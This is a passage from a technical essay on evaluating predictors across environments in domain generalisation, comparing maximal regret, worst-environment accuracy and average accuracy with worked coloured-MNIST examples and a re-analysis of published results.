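| Estimate 0.6 | 0.25 + 0 = 0.25 | 0.01 + 0.25 = 0.26 | **0.26** | 0.21 | 0 | 0.21 |
| Reference | 0.04 | 0.26 | | | | |

Minimising the highest risk selects 0.6, while minimising maximal regret selects 0.3. The reference risks have a spread of 0.22, which is more than enough to reverse the ranking when the highest risks differ by only 0.03.

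The choice of 0.3 doesn't depend on the short list of reference candidates. Measured against the true means, 0.3 has regrets of 0.04 and 0.04, and 0.6 has regrets of 0.25 and 0.01. Average risk is also lower for 0.3, at 0.165 compared with 0.255 for 0.6.

Minimising the highest risk selects 0.6 because the second source has a high variance. Suppose that source keeps its mean of 0.5 but has variance $v$. The highest risk of 0.3 is then $0.04 + v$, and that of 0.6 is the larger of 0.25 and $0.01 + v$. Minimising the highest risk selects 0.3 when $v$ is below 0.21 and 0.6 when $v$ is above it. Minimising maximal regret selects 0.3 for every $v$, because the variance cancels when regret is calculated. Freni and colleagues give the general version for regression, again assuming that the class contains each environment's regression function. The predictor with the lowest maximal regret doesn't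 change with the noise levels, and it is the one that would minimise the highest risk if there were no noise.

In the conference version of the paper, Agarwal and Zhang use a different example, with every coin whose probability $\mu$ of producing 1 is between one half and one, and any estimate from 0 to 1. The estimate 1/2 has a risk of 1/4 on every coin, and no other estimate has a lower maximum risk. But its regret is also 1/4 on a coin that always produces 1. The estimate 3/4 has a maximal regret of only 1/16, reached on the fair coin and on the coin that always produces 1. Its maximum risk is 5/16, so compared with 1/2 it raises the maximum risk by 1/16 and lowers the maximal regret by 3/16. The estimate 1/2 is still better on coins with $\mu$ below 5/8, because it is closer to their true mean.

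Hastings, Jung and colleagues (2024), in *Taking a Moment for Distributional Robustness*, explain why regret may be closer to what a developer wants. With data from one source, minimising squared error approaches the true average label for each input, because noise adds the same amount to every predictor's error. With several sources, noise adds a different amount in each, so the predictor with the lowest worst-case error may be far from the true averages. Hastings and colleagues argue that the goal should be to minimise the largest distance from the true averages. For squared error, minimising maximal regret does this if the class of predictors contains the function that gives those averages. Their argument applies to developers who care about that distance. Others may care about total error, since a wrong diagnosis harms a patient whether noise or a poor predictor caused it.

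### An example against maximal regret

Agarwal and Zhang's second example is the three-function example discussed under Chernoff's objection. The table below also gives the average and highest risks, where $\varepsilon$ is a small positive number.

| | Risk on $P_1$ | Risk on $P_2$ | Average risk | Highest risk | Regret on $P_1$ | Regret on $P_2$ | Maximal regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
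| $f_1$ | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| $f_2$ | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 | **0.5** |
| $f_3$ | $0.5+\varepsilon$ | 0.4 | $\mathbf{0.45+\varepsilon/2}$ | $\mathbf{0.5+\varepsilon}$ | $0.5+\varepsilon$ | 0 | $0.5+\varepsilon$ |

With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, moving from $f_2$ to $f_3$ raises the risk on $P_1$ by 0.01 and lowers it on $P_2$ by 0.5. Minimising maximal regret still selects $f_2$, because its maximal regret is 0.50 and that of $f_3$ is 0.51. Minimising the highest risk selects $f_3$, which Agarwal and Zhang call arguably the right choice. Average risk is also lowest for $f_3$. It is highest for $f_2$, higher even than for $f_1$, which neither of the other two criteria selects.

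This happens because the reference on $P_1$ is $f_1$, which is perfect there, and neither of the others comes close. Both have a regret of about 0.5 on $P_1$, so a difference of 0.01 there decides the ranking and the large difference on $P_2$ has no effect. Agarwal and Zhang expect this problem in practice when the best functions for different distributions have very different risks, possibly because of overfitting. A tester should therefore check whether a reference with an exceptionally good result learned something a shared predictor could also learn.

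Worst-environment accuracy can fail in a similar way. A predictor with accuracies of 61% and 62% beats one with 60% and 95%, because the higher figure in each pair has no influence on the score. Any score that takes a maximum or minimum can let a tiny difference in one environment outweigh a large one elsewhere. Hastings and colleagues mention an approach to fairness that first minimises the error of the worst group, then breaks ties by the second-worst group, and so on. This approach would still select $f_2$ if applied to regret, since 0.50 and 0.51 aren't tied. $f_3$ would win only if the tester treated small differences as ties, for example those below 0.02.

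Kurtz and van Parys object to regret more broadly. They consider where to place a service hub to minimise the average squared distance to future customers, whose locations are uncertain. The regret of a hub is its squared distance from the customers' true mean location, so the hub with the lowest maximal regret is at the centre of the set of possible means. In their example, this hub has a higher average squared distance than one placed at the predicted mean if the prediction is right, and its worst case is also higher for every size of prediction error they consider. They attribute this to regret counting gains missed in favourable scenarios as much as losses in bad ones.

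In domain generalisation, the favourable scenarios are environments with a high attainable accuracy. A predictor chosen for low regret may give up accuracy in a hard environment to come closer to the attainable accuracy in an easy one. That is a fault if the developer wants to protect the environment with the lowest accuracy. The loss in worst-environment accuracy can't exceed the maximal regret, but it can still be large. In Agarwal and Zhang's second example, the maximal regret is 0.5 and choosing $f_2$ raises the highest risk from 0.51 to 0.9.

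### Low regret with poor accuracy

The main objection to maximal regret is that a predictor can have almost no regret and still be too inaccurate to use. Suppose two diagnoses are equally common and the scans in one hospital are so poor that no classifier exceeds 55% accuracy. A predictor with 54% accuracy has a regret of 1 point, but it is only 4 points better than tossing a coin. In another hospital, where 99% is attainable, a predictor with 92% accuracy has a regret of 7 points and might still be very useful.

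Konti and colleagues found both situations in one experiment with artificial data, where they could calculate each group's lowest attainable loss. Giving each of the three possible labels equal probability would result in a loss of 1.10. The largest group had only very noisy tests, so its lowest attainable loss was 1.01. The smallest group had the most informative tests and a lowest attainable loss of 0.15. After training with group DRO, the regrets were 0.02 in the largest group and 0.51 in the smallest, so the losses were about 1.03 and 0.66. Predictions for the largest group were therefore close to the best possible even though they were barely better than uniform guesses, while those for the smallest group were far better but had much more room for improvement.

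The objection is correct, and no choice of reference classifier fully removes it, because subtraction discards the absolute level. But a developer who has both accuracy and regret can distinguish two situations that look the same from the 54% alone. If accuracy and regret are both low, and the reference is good, a better training method won't help much, and the hospital needs better scans or additional tests. If accuracy is low and regret is high, a better predictor exists, at least for that hospital on its own.

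Maximal regret does imply a minimum accuracy if the references are known. Rearranging the lower limit gives

$$\min_e A_e \;\ge\; \min_e B_e - \max_e (B_e - A_e).$$

If the lowest reference accuracy is 90% and the maximal regret is 5 points, the predictor is at least 85% accurate in every tested environment. If the lowest reference accuracy is 55%, the same regret guarantees only 50% accuracy. Readers can't calculate this minimum from a leaderboard that publishes maximal regret without the reference accuracies.

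### Choosing a score and an accuracy floor

As in the two-hospital example, average accuracy measures how often the predictor is right in a randomly chosen test environment, worst-environment accuracy is its lowest accuracy in any environment, and maximal regret is the most accuracy any environment could gain by using its reference classifier instead. *Worst-case low-rank approximations* (2026), which concerns methods that compress data from several domains into a few dimensions, likewise distinguishes the error in the worst domain from the extra error a domain incurs because all domains share one compressed representation.

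Singh and colleagues argue that such choices are normative and belong to the system's operators, such as doctors, who often have no contact with the engineers building it. A cautious operator might prefer a worst-case criterion, while one who knows the deployment environment well might prefer an average. If testers publish $A_e$ and $B_e$ for every environment, each operator can calculate the score that suits them.

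None of the three scores includes a minimum standard. An operator deciding whether to use a predictor at all needs one, because the best candidate may still be worse than current practice. The simplest method is to set an accuracy floor for each environment, exclude every predictor that falls below the floor in any of them, and choose the remaining predictor with the lowest maximal regret. In the two-hospital example, a floor of 65% would exclude Q and R and leave P, despite its regret of 15 points.

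The floor should depend on how the predictor will be used, and could for instance be the accuracy doctors reach without it. A single floor for all environments may be impossible to meet, because the best attainable accuracy in some of them may be lower. Kurtz and van Parys report the same weakness in satisficing, a method that sets a target cost and limits how quickly the actual cost can rise above the target as predictions get worse. The target is arbitrary, and sometimes no decision can meet the requirement. If the best attainable accuracy at a hospital is 55% and doctors there reach 80% on their own, it is sensible to leave the predictor off at that hospital and calculate maximal regret over the others.

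## How gains in one environment cost accuracy in another

When a feature predicts the label well in one environment and badly in another, a fixed predictor that relies on it gains accuracy in the first at the expense of the second. The size of this trade-off can be calculated exactly in coloured MNIST, a standard test for domain generalisation. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues introduced the task in *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019) by colouring MNIST's handwritten digits red or green. The label is 0 for the digits 0 to 4 and 1 for 5 to 9, but a random quarter of the labels are flipped. The relation between colour and label changes from one environment to the next.

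### The coloured-digit model

Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, reduce each image to two bits, one for shape and one for colour. This leaves out the difficulty of reading the digits. The model makes four assumptions:

- Labels 0 and 1 are equally common.
- Shape indicates the correct label with probability 0.75, whatever the label and the environment.
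- A digit with label 1 is red with probability $e$, and a digit with label 0 is red with probability $1-e$.
- Shape and colour are independent given the label.

Red and green are then equally common, and $P(Y=1\mid\text{red}) = e$. Each value of $e$ defines an environment. At $e=0$ every red digit has label 0 and every green digit has label 1, and at $e=1$ the labels are swapped. At $e=0.5$ colour carries no information about the label.

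There are only four possible inputs, so the Bayes classifier can be worked out by hand. The table gives the joint probability of each input and label.

| Shape indicates | Colour | Probability with label 1 | Probability with label 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | red | $0.375e$ | $0.125(1-e)$ |
| 1 | green | $0.375(1-e)$ | $0.125e$ |
| 0 | red | $0.125e$ | $0.375(1-e)$ |
| 0 | green | $0.125(1-e)$ | $0.375e$ |

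The Bayes classifier chooses the more probable label in each row, so its accuracy is the sum of the larger entries:

$$B(e) = \max\big(0.75e,\ 0.25(1-e)\big) + \max\big(0.75(1-e),\ 0.25e\big).$$

When $e$ is below 0.25, the sum is $0.25(1-e) + 0.75(1-e) = 1-e$. Between 0.25 and 0.75 it is $0.75e + 0.75(1-e) = 0.75$, and above 0.75 it is $e$. Therefore

$$B(e) = \max(0.75,\ e,\ 1-e).$$

The Bayes classifier can use colour alone when $e$ is near 0 or 1, and shape alone when $e$ is near 0.5. Using both is never more accurate than using the stronger of the two, because the classifier has to follow one of them whenever they predict different labels. The formula gives the reference accuracies that Singh and colleagues list for their coloured digits, such as 100% at $e=0$, 90% at $e=0.1$ and 75% at $e=0.5$.

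### Why accuracy is linear in e

The rule that red means 0 and green means 1 is perfect at $e=0$. In general, it gives the correct label for a share $1-e$ of the images (the matching group) and the wrong label for the remaining share $e$ (the contradicting group). *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) uses the term "bias-conflicting" for examples like those in the contradicting group.

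Changing $e$ changes only these shares. Within each group the two labels stay equally common, and shape is still right 75% of the time. A fixed predictor therefore has the same accuracy $a$ on the matching group and $b$ on the contradicting group in every environment, and its overall accuracy is

$$A_e(f) = (1-e)\,a + e\,b.$$

This is a straight line in $e$. At $e=0$ all images match, so $a$ is the accuracy there, and $b$ is the accuracy at $e=1$. A predictor with 80% accuracy at $e=0$ and 60% at $e=1$ must have 70% at $e=0.5$. Worst-group accuracy over the two groups is $\min(a,b)$, the lower of the two endpoint accuracies.

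Risk is also linear in $e$ under any other loss, and a trade-off can appear under another loss even when it doesn't appear in accuracy. Kamath and colleagues describe a variant in which shape is right 90% of the time. Standard training and IRM then produce predictors that assign the same labels, with 90% accuracy in every environment. But the predictor from standard training is more confident when colour agrees with shape. Its squared-error loss is 0.15 at $e=0.2$ and 0.28 at $e=0.9$, while the IRM predictor's loss is 0.18 in both.

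### The 25-point limit

At $e=0.5$, a fixed predictor's accuracy is halfway between $a$ and $b$, and it can't exceed the Bayes accuracy of 75%. So $a+b \le 1.5$. The Bayes accuracy is 100% at both ends, which gives

$$\underbrace{(1-a)}_{\text{regret at } e=0} + \underbrace{(1-b)}_{\text{regret at } e=1} = 2-(a+b) \ \ge\ 0.5.$$

The two regrets add up to at least 50 points, so no fixed predictor tested at both ends can have a maximal regret below 25 points. The shape-only rule reaches this limit, since its accuracy is 75% everywhere and the Bayes accuracy is never above 100%. It is the only rule that does, because a maximal regret of 25 requires $a = b = 0.75$, which means 75% accuracy at $e=0.5$, and only a rule that always follows shape is that accurate there.

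More training data can't lower the limit, because the proof applies to every possible predictor. A maximal regret of 30 points on these environments is therefore only 5 points worse than the best a fixed predictor can achieve.

Starting from the shape-only rule, a developer can gain accuracy at $e=0$ by following colour when it disagrees with shape. At $e=0$ the two disagree on 25% of images, and colour is always right. At $e=1$ they disagree on 75% of images, and colour is always wrong. Each point gained at $e=0$ therefore costs three points at $e=1$. If the predictor follows colour in a share $t$ of the disagreements, chosen at random, its accuracy is

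$$A_e = 0.75 + t\,(0.25 - e).$$

Using colour helps when $e$ is below 0.25 and hurts when $e$ is above it. In the original task, the training environments have $e=0.1$ and $e=0.2$, so colour is right 90% and 80% of the time and looks more useful than shape. In the test environment, where $e=0.9$, the colour-only rule has 10% accuracy and a regret of 80 points, compared with 15 points for the shape-only rule.

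When the test environments include both ends of the range, maximal regret and worst-environment accuracy rank all fixed predictors in the same order. The graph of the reference accuracy $B(e)$ is V-shaped with a flat bottom, and a fixed predictor's accuracy is a straight line, so the gap between them is largest at one of the ends. The reference accuracy is 100% at both ends, so maximal regret equals $1-\min(a,b)$, where $a$ and $b$ are the predictor's accuracies there and $\min(a,b)$ is its worst-environment accuracy.

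### Three rules with the same average

The two scores can disagree when the tests cover only part of the range. Suppose a tester uses six environments, with $e$ from 0 to 0.5 in steps of 0.1, and compares three rules. The shape-only rule predicts the label that the shape indicates. The colour-only rule predicts 0 for red and 1 for green. The combined rule predicts 1 only for a green digit whose shape indicates 1.

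| | Accuracy at $e=0$ | Accuracy at $e=0.5$ | Average | Worst environment | Regret at $e=0$ | Regret at $e=0.5$ | Maximal regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes classifier | 100 | 75 | | | | | |
| Shape-only | 75 | 75 | 75 | **75** | 25 | 0 | 25 |
| Colour-only | 100 | 50 | 75 | 50 | 0 | 25 | 25 |
| Combined | 87.5 | 62.5 | 75 | 62.5 | 12.5 | 12.5 | **12.5** |

The combined rule always predicts 0 when shape and colour disagree, so it follows colour on red digits and shape on green ones. The two kinds of disagreement are equally common in every environment, so the rule has the same accuracy as a predictor with $t=0.5$.

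All three rules have an average accuracy of 75% because the average value of $e$ is 0.25, where using colour neither helps nor hurts. With more environments near $e=0$, colour-only would have the highest average. Worst-environment accuracy selects shape-only, which never falls below 75%. Maximal regret selects the combined rule, which is 12.5 points below the best accuracy at each end of the tested range, while each of the other rules is 25 points below it at one end.

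No fixed predictor can have a maximal regret below 12.5 points in these tests. Because accuracy is linear in $e$, a predictor's accuracy at $e=0.25$ is halfway between its accuracies at $e=0$ and $e=0.5$. The accuracy at $e=0.25$ can't exceed $B(0.25) = 75\%$, so the accuracies at the two ends add up to at most 150%. The Bayes accuracies at the two ends add up to 175%. The two regrets therefore sum to at least 25 points, and the larger is at least 12.5. This holds even though the tests don't include $e=0.25$.

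Other rules reach the same minimum. One tosses a coin whenever shape and colour disagree, and it matches the combined rule's accuracy in every environment. The two rules differ when the images are divided into four groups by label and colour, as *Invariance Pair Guidance* (2025) does. The combined rule calls every red digit 0, so its accuracy on red digits with label 1 is 0%. The coin-tossing rule's two worst groups are red digits with label 1 and green digits with label 0, and its accuracy on each is 37.5%. If label 1 meant that a patient had a disease, the combined rule would miss every sick patient with a red image, and maximal regret over environments would not show it.

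Whether maximal regret selects the combined rule also depends on the reference classifier. If the reference were an invariant oracle with 75% accuracy in every environment, shape-only would have no regret in any of them, while the combined rule would have 12.5 points of regret at $e=0.5$. Maximal regret would then select shape-only too.

### Pareto dominance

A predictor's accuracy profile lists its accuracy in each test environment. One profile Pareto-dominates another if it is at least as high in every environment and higher in at least one. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) defines dominance the same way for any set of metrics. If only these accuracies matter, there is no reason to choose a dominated predictor.

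None of the three rules above dominates another, because their lines cross at $e=0.25$. All three dominate the reversed colour rule (red means 1, green means 0), whose accuracy is $e$ and never exceeds 50% in these tests. If the tests went up to $e=1$, the reversed rule would be 100% accurate there and none of the three would dominate it.

A predictor that dominates another always has higher average accuracy, but the two can tie on worst-environment accuracy and maximal regret. Suppose the reference accuracy is 90% in each of two environments. A predictor with accuracies of 80% and 60% dominates one with 75% and 60%, yet both have a worst-environment accuracy of 60% and a maximal regret of 30 points. Breaking ties by average accuracy prevents the dominated predictor from being chosen.

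Dominance can rule out an invariant predictor. If the tests cover only $e$ from 0 to 0.2, colour-only is at least 80% accurate in every environment and dominates shape-only. Its worst-environment accuracy is also higher, so ignoring an unstable feature is not always the cautious choice, though it is when the environments include one where the feature is useless or misleading.

*Prediction-Intervention Games and Invariant Sets* (Kühne, Schur and Peters, 2026) studies this question when people can react to a predictor. In its example, an insurer predicts claims from a car's safety features and colour, and a customer can choose another colour to get a lower premium without becoming less likely to claim. The paper gives conditions under which a certain invariant predictor has the lowest worst-case risk of all predictors, and shows by examples that this result can fail without them.

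Ruling out dominated predictors usually leaves several candidates. For $e$ from 0 to 0.5, no fixed predictor dominates any member of the family $A_e = 0.75 + t(0.25-e)$ with $t$ between 0 and 1. Worst-environment accuracy is highest at $t=0$ and maximal regret is lowest at $t=0.5$, while average accuracy is the same for every $t$. The engineering guide recommends plotting all the undominated options instead of reporting one setting per method. Here the plot would be a line from 75% at both $e=0$ and $e=0.5$ to 100% at $e=0$ and 50% at $e=0.5$. An operator could see from it that accuracy at $e=0.5$ falls by one point for each point gained at $e=0$.

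Singh and colleagues apply dominance to summaries of the risks instead of to single environments. In their version, one predictor dominates another if its summary risk is no higher at any level of risk aversion and lower at some level. The summary ranges from the average risk, for the least cautious operator, to the highest risk, for the most cautious.

### When a predictor can infer the environment

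The 25-point limit applies to fixed predictors. A predictor that knew $e$ could use the Bayes classifier for each environment and have no regret anywhere. Inferring $e$ from a single image isn't enough, because a fixed predictor already uses everything in that image. A batch of images from the same environment contains more information about $e$, even without labels.

Among red digits, the share whose shape indicates 1 is $0.75e + 0.25(1-e) = 0.25 + 0.5e$. The predictor can compute this share and solve for $e$. If shape indicates 1 on 30% of the red digits, then $e$ is 0.1 and colour is the better guide. With 1,000 red digits, the standard error of this estimate is about 0.03, small enough to distinguish 0.1 from the threshold of 0.25.

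*Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* (2023) proves a general version. Suppose a stable feature predicts the label in the same way everywhere, is informative in the test environment, and is independent of the unstable feature given the label. Then enough unlabelled data from the test environment make it possible to learn the Bayes classifier for that environment. The proposed method, Stable Feature Boosting, works in four steps:

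1. Train a predictor on the stable features, using the training environments.
2. Use its predictions as provisional labels for the unlabelled test data, and fit a second predictor to them from the unstable features.
3. Correct the second predictor for the estimated error rate of the provisional labels.
4. Combine the two predictors, giving more weight to the more informative one.

One experiment used artificial data with the same structure as the coloured-digit model. The stable signal was right 75% of the time. The unstable signal was right 95% and 70% of the time in the two training environments but only 10% in the test environment, where the best attainable accuracy was 90%. Standard training reached a test accuracy of 9.9%. Adapting to the unlabelled test data raised Stable Feature Boosting's accuracy from 74.7% to 89.2% and reduced its regret from about 15 points to about 1.

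This gain depends on shape being as reliable in the new environment as in training. Suppose shape is right only 60% of the time in an environment with $e=0.1$. Shape then indicates 1 on 42% of red digits, and a predictor that still assumes shape is right 75% of the time estimates $e$ as 0.34. It therefore follows shape and gets 60% accuracy, although following colour would give 90%. Predictors that use unlabelled test data are also doing domain adaptation, so a benchmark should report them separately from fixed predictors.

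A predictor that recognises the mark of hospital A's scanner can apply what it learned from A's patients, but an unfamiliar mark shows only that the hospital is new, not how its images relate to its diagnoses. Singh and colleagues instead let the operator choose a level of risk aversion at deployment, which changes the predictor's rule. The limit holds for any single setting, but not for an operator who changes the setting between environments.

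### Trade-offs in real data

The same kind of trade-off appears in published results on real images, where $e$ is not known. *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* also compares methods on PACS, a dataset of photographs, art paintings, cartoons and sketches. ACTIR, a method that looks for stable features, was more accurate than standard training on art paintings (82.5% against 79.3%) but less accurate on sketches (62.1% against 65.4%). It was also more accurate on photographs and cartoons, so its average accuracy was higher (79.0% against 78.0%), but its worst-environment accuracy was lower. As in DomainBed, each accuracy comes from different models, so the trade-off is between methods, not within one model.

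Trade-offs can also exist between groups within one hospital. In many benchmarks, models with higher accuracy in the training environment tend to have higher accuracy in new ones, which researchers often take as a sign that harmful accidental correlations are rare. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue that this pattern often comes from pooling very different examples. Their method, OODSelect, finds subsets of the new data where the pattern does not hold.

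The effect of pooling is easy to reproduce with coloured digits. At $e=0.2$, the colour-only, combined and shape-only models have accuracies of 80%, 77.5% and 75%. The ranking reverses on the fifth of the images where colour is misleading, with accuracies of 0%, 37.5% and 75% respectively.

MIT EECS's summary of the study, *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, reports that some of the chest X-ray models that did best at one hospital did worst on up to 75% of patients at a second hospital, even though their average accuracy there was high. This is strong evidence that a hospital-wide average can hide a reversal affecting most patients. However, the 75% figure is the share of patients affected, not the loss of accuracy, and it is the upper end of what a deliberate search found. A typical group of patients may show a much smaller reversal or none.

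Training can produce a similar trade-off within one model. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) fine-tuned two models that answer questions about images, Llama-3.2-11B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, on a growing variety of examples with accidental correlations. Both models became more accurate on new kinds of accidental correlation but less accurate on ordinary images. The paper suggests that the models may have learned new shortcuts, in which case different training might avoid some of the loss. No training method, however, can get a fixed predictor below the 25-point limit in the coloured-digit model.

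## What the 2024 coloured-digit study measured

Singh and colleagues presented coloured-digit experiments at the International Conference on Machine Learning in July 2024. They reported each method's maximal regret and its accuracy in eleven environments, so a reader can compare the three scores on trained networks and check whether the straight lines from the previous section appear in practice.

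### The training and test environments

As before, $e$ is the probability that a red digit has label 1, and shape indicates the correct label 75% of the time. Singh and colleagues trained on ten environments. In seven, a red digit rarely has label 1, with $e$ at 0.01, 0.02, 0.05, 0.07, 0.09, 0.12 and 0.14. The other three, with $e$ at 0.58, 0.7 and 0.99, represent conditions that are scarce in the training data, as some languages are in text datasets. They tested on eleven environments, with $e$ from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1.

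The study describes the ten values as a sample from a long-tailed Beta(0.9, 1) distribution. But that distribution is nearly flat, with a density that falls only from 1.13 at a value of 0.1 to 0.9 at a value of 1. The probability of a value up to 0.14 is $0.14^{0.9}$, or 17%, so a sample of ten should contain about two such values. This sample contains seven, and only about 3 samples in 10,000 would contain seven or more. It is therefore safer to apply the results to these ten environments than to the stated distribution.

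The ten training values of $e$ average 0.277. Because accuracy is linear in $e$, a fixed predictor's average accuracy over the ten training environments equals its accuracy at $e=0.277$. At that value, the colour-only rule is 72.3% accurate and the shape-only rule 75%, so a perfect learner that maximised only average accuracy would follow shape. But the margin is small, and a network can recognise colour much more easily than a handwritten digit.

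Seven of the methods produce fixed predictors: ERM, group DRO, SD, IGA, IRM, VREx and EQRM. Training lasted 600 steps, and the first 400 were plain ERM because the other methods did poorly without this start. An eighth predictor, the oracle, is ERM trained on greyscale images, so it can't use colour. The last two methods, Inf-Task and imprecise risk optimisation (IRO), let the operator adjust a setting after training.

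### The results by each score

The table shows the accuracies at three of the eleven values of $e$ and the maximal regret, both as printed by Singh and colleagues. They didn't print the average accuracy, the lowest accuracy or the recalculated regret, which are calculated from all eleven accuracies.

| | $e=0$ | $e=0.5$ | $e=1$ | Average | Worst environment | Maximal regret, printed | Maximal regret, recalculated |
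|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 96.1 | 59.2 | 28.3 | 59.9 | 28.3 | 72.7 | 71.7 |
| Group DRO | 54.1 | 64.5 | 75.5 | 64.4 | 54.1 | 46.9 | 45.9 |
| SD | 52.1 | 63.7 | 73.3 | 62.7 | 52.1 | 47.9 | 47.9 |
| IGA | 71.8 | 65.2 | 50.3 | 64.6 | 50.3 | 49.7 | 49.7 |
| IRM | 72.0 | 69.7 | 67.7 | 70.5 | 67.7 | 32.3 | 32.3 |
| EQRM | 67.8 | 69.1 | 72.1 | 70.0 | 67.7 | 32.2 | 32.2 |
| VREx | 72.7 | 69.5 | 68.5 | 70.7 | 68.5 | 31.5 | 31.5 |
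| Greyscale oracle | 73.5 | 73.5 | 73.5 | 73.5 | 73.5 | 27.9 | 26.5 |
| Inf-Task | 96.0 | 61.3 | 68.3 | 71.3 | 61.3 | 31.7 | 31.7 |
| IRO | 95.8 | 69.5 | 70.3 | 74.7 | 68.9 | 29.7 | 29.7 |
| Bayes classifier | 100 | 75 | 100 | 83.2 | 75 | | |

ERM relied heavily on colour. Interpolating between its accuracies at $e=0.2$ and $e=0.3$ gives about 73.5% at $e=0.277$, the same as the greyscale oracle. The two were therefore almost equally accurate when averaged over the training domains, but at $e=1$ the oracle was right on 73.5% of images and ERM on only 28.3%.

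Group DRO erred in the opposite direction. It is trained to minimise the highest risk, and in theory the shape-only rule does that best, with 75% accuracy in every environment. Despite this goal, the trained network reached only 54.1% at $e=0$, and VREx, IRM and EQRM all had much higher worst-environment accuracy.

Among the seven fixed predictors, IGA ranks fourth on average accuracy but sixth on maximal regret. It has a higher average than SD (64.6% against 62.7%) but also a higher maximal regret (49.7 points against 47.9), because it does badly at $e=1$, where SD does well. IGA also has a slightly higher average than group DRO, but its maximal regret is almost 4 points higher.

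Worst-environment accuracy gives the same order as maximal regret, except that IRM and EQRM tie at 67.7% accuracy but have regrets of 32.3 and 32.2 points. As the previous section explained, the two scores must agree on fixed predictors when the tests include both $e=0$ and $e=1$. IRM and EQRM tie only because EQRM's lowest accuracy is at $e=0.1$, a tenth of a point below its accuracy at $e=0$.

For the fixed predictors, reporting maximal regret added almost no information beyond the lowest accuracy in each row. The study provides no evidence that either score is better.

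### The same results on half the range

The two scores give different results if the tester keeps only the first six environments, from $e=0$ to $e=0.5$. The accuracies below come from the same published rows.

| | Average | Worst environment | Maximal regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | **76.4** | 59.2 | **15.8** |
| VREx | 71.4 | 69.5 | 27.3 |
| IRM | 71.6 | **69.7** | 28.0 |
| IGA | 70.5 | 65.2 | 28.2 |
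| EQRM | 68.7 | 67.7 | 32.2 |
| Group DRO | 58.9 | 54.1 | 45.9 |
| SD | 57.5 | 52.1 | 47.9 |

ERM, which came last on all three scores over the full range, now has the highest average accuracy and by far the lowest maximal regret. It ranks only fifth on worst-environment accuracy, with a low of 59.2% at $e=0.5$, where the best attainable is 75%. IRM never falls below 69.7%, but at $e=0$ it is 28 points short of what a classifier that used colour could reach.

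On this evidence, an operator who expected colour to be helpful or useless, but never misleading, could reasonably choose ERM. With five more test environments included, ERM becomes a very poor choice. The set of environments matters more here than the choice between maximal regret and worst-environment accuracy.

### Errors and oddities in the table

Three of the printed regrets don't match the accuracies beside them. ERM's should be 71.7 instead of 72.7, group DRO's 45.9 instead of 46.9, and the oracle's 26.5 instead of 27.9. The first two look like subtraction errors. The conference text of Singh and colleagues has the same three figures as the preprint. Correcting them doesn't change any method's rank.

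The paper also has two obvious misprints. Group DRO's accuracy at $e=0.3$ appears as 595, presumably for 59.5. Inf-Task's accuracy at $e=0.5$ is 61.3 in the full table and 63.1 in a shorter one, probably because someone swapped two digits. Neither misprint affects any of the maximal regrets.

The reference accuracies are exactly the values that the formula for the Bayes classifier gives, although the caption describes them as the results of a learner trained separately in each environment. A trained network would score somewhat lower, as the greyscale oracle does with 73.5% instead of 75%. Each regret therefore includes a percentage point or two that even training on the test environment might not have recovered.

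A more serious problem affects five rows. At $e=0.9$, the accuracies of SD, IRM, IGA, EQRM and VREx are 70.3, 69.7, 57.7, 71.4 and 71.6. The same five numbers appear in another experiment in the paper, which used only $e=0.1$ and $e=0.2$ for training, and this can hardly be a coincidence. Perhaps only these cells came from the other experiment. The maximal regrets would then be unaffected, since they all come from $e=0$ or $e=1$. But if the whole rows came from it, these five methods were never trained on an environment where colour was misleading, while ERM, group DRO and IRO were trained on three, and the table understates how well the five can perform.

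IGA's row also doesn't fit a single fixed predictor or an average of several, whose accuracies must lie on a straight line when plotted against $e$. SD's accuracies stay within about 1 point of the line through their two endpoints, and group DRO's within 1.2 points of theirs, but IGA's rise well above theirs. At $e=0.3$, the line gives 65.4%, but the table gives 72.1%. If each test used 10,000 images, the size of MNIST's test set, the standard error would be only about half a point, too small to explain the gap. Picking the better of two models in each environment can't explain it either, because that would put the middle of the row below the line.

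The bulge affects the comparison between IGA and SD. The eleven values of $e$ average 0.5, so a fixed predictor's average accuracy is midway between its accuracies at the ends. For SD this midpoint is 62.7%, the same as the average in the table. For IGA it is 61.1%, compared with 64.6% in the table. A single predictor with IGA's end accuracies would have scored worse than SD on both average accuracy and maximal regret. The two scores rank IGA and SD differently in the published numbers, but they may not do so for any actual models.

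The full table also lacks error margins. In the experiment with two training environments, the margins for the seven fixed predictors, when they started from ERM, ranged from ±0.4 points for EQRM to ±3.3 for IGA. If the margins in the full table are similar, VREx, EQRM and IRM are too close in regret to rank (31.5, 32.2 and 32.3), but the gap of almost 14 points between these three and group DRO is too large to be noise.

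### How imprecise risk optimisation works

IRO is meant for engineers who don't know how cautious the operator will want to be. *Imprecise Learning* (2024), a plain-language account of the idea, describes choosing the level of caution during training as an arbitrary commitment made under uncertainty. It proposes that developers instead work with a set of possible distributions, called a credal set.

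In IRO the operator chooses a number $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 after training. A higher $\lambda$ means more caution. The number determines how to combine the risks in the different environments, by a formula from finance called conditional value-at-risk (CVaR). CVaR at level $\lambda$ is the average risk over the worst share $1-\lambda$ of the environments. With $m$ environments, and when $k=(1-\lambda)m$ is a whole number,

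$$\text{CVaR}_\lambda(f) = \frac{1}{k}\,\big(\text{sum of the } k \text{ highest values of } R_e(f)\big).$$

When $k$ isn't a whole number, the borderline environment gets partial weight. The formula gives the ordinary average at $\lambda=0$ and only the highest risk as $\lambda$ approaches 1.

The colour-only rule has risk $e$ in each of the ten training environments. At $\lambda=0$ its CVaR is the mean of all ten risks, 27.7%. At $\lambda=0.7$ it is the mean of 0.58, 0.7 and 0.99, or 75.7%, and at $\lambda=0.9$ it is 99%. The shape-only rule has a CVaR of 25% at every level.

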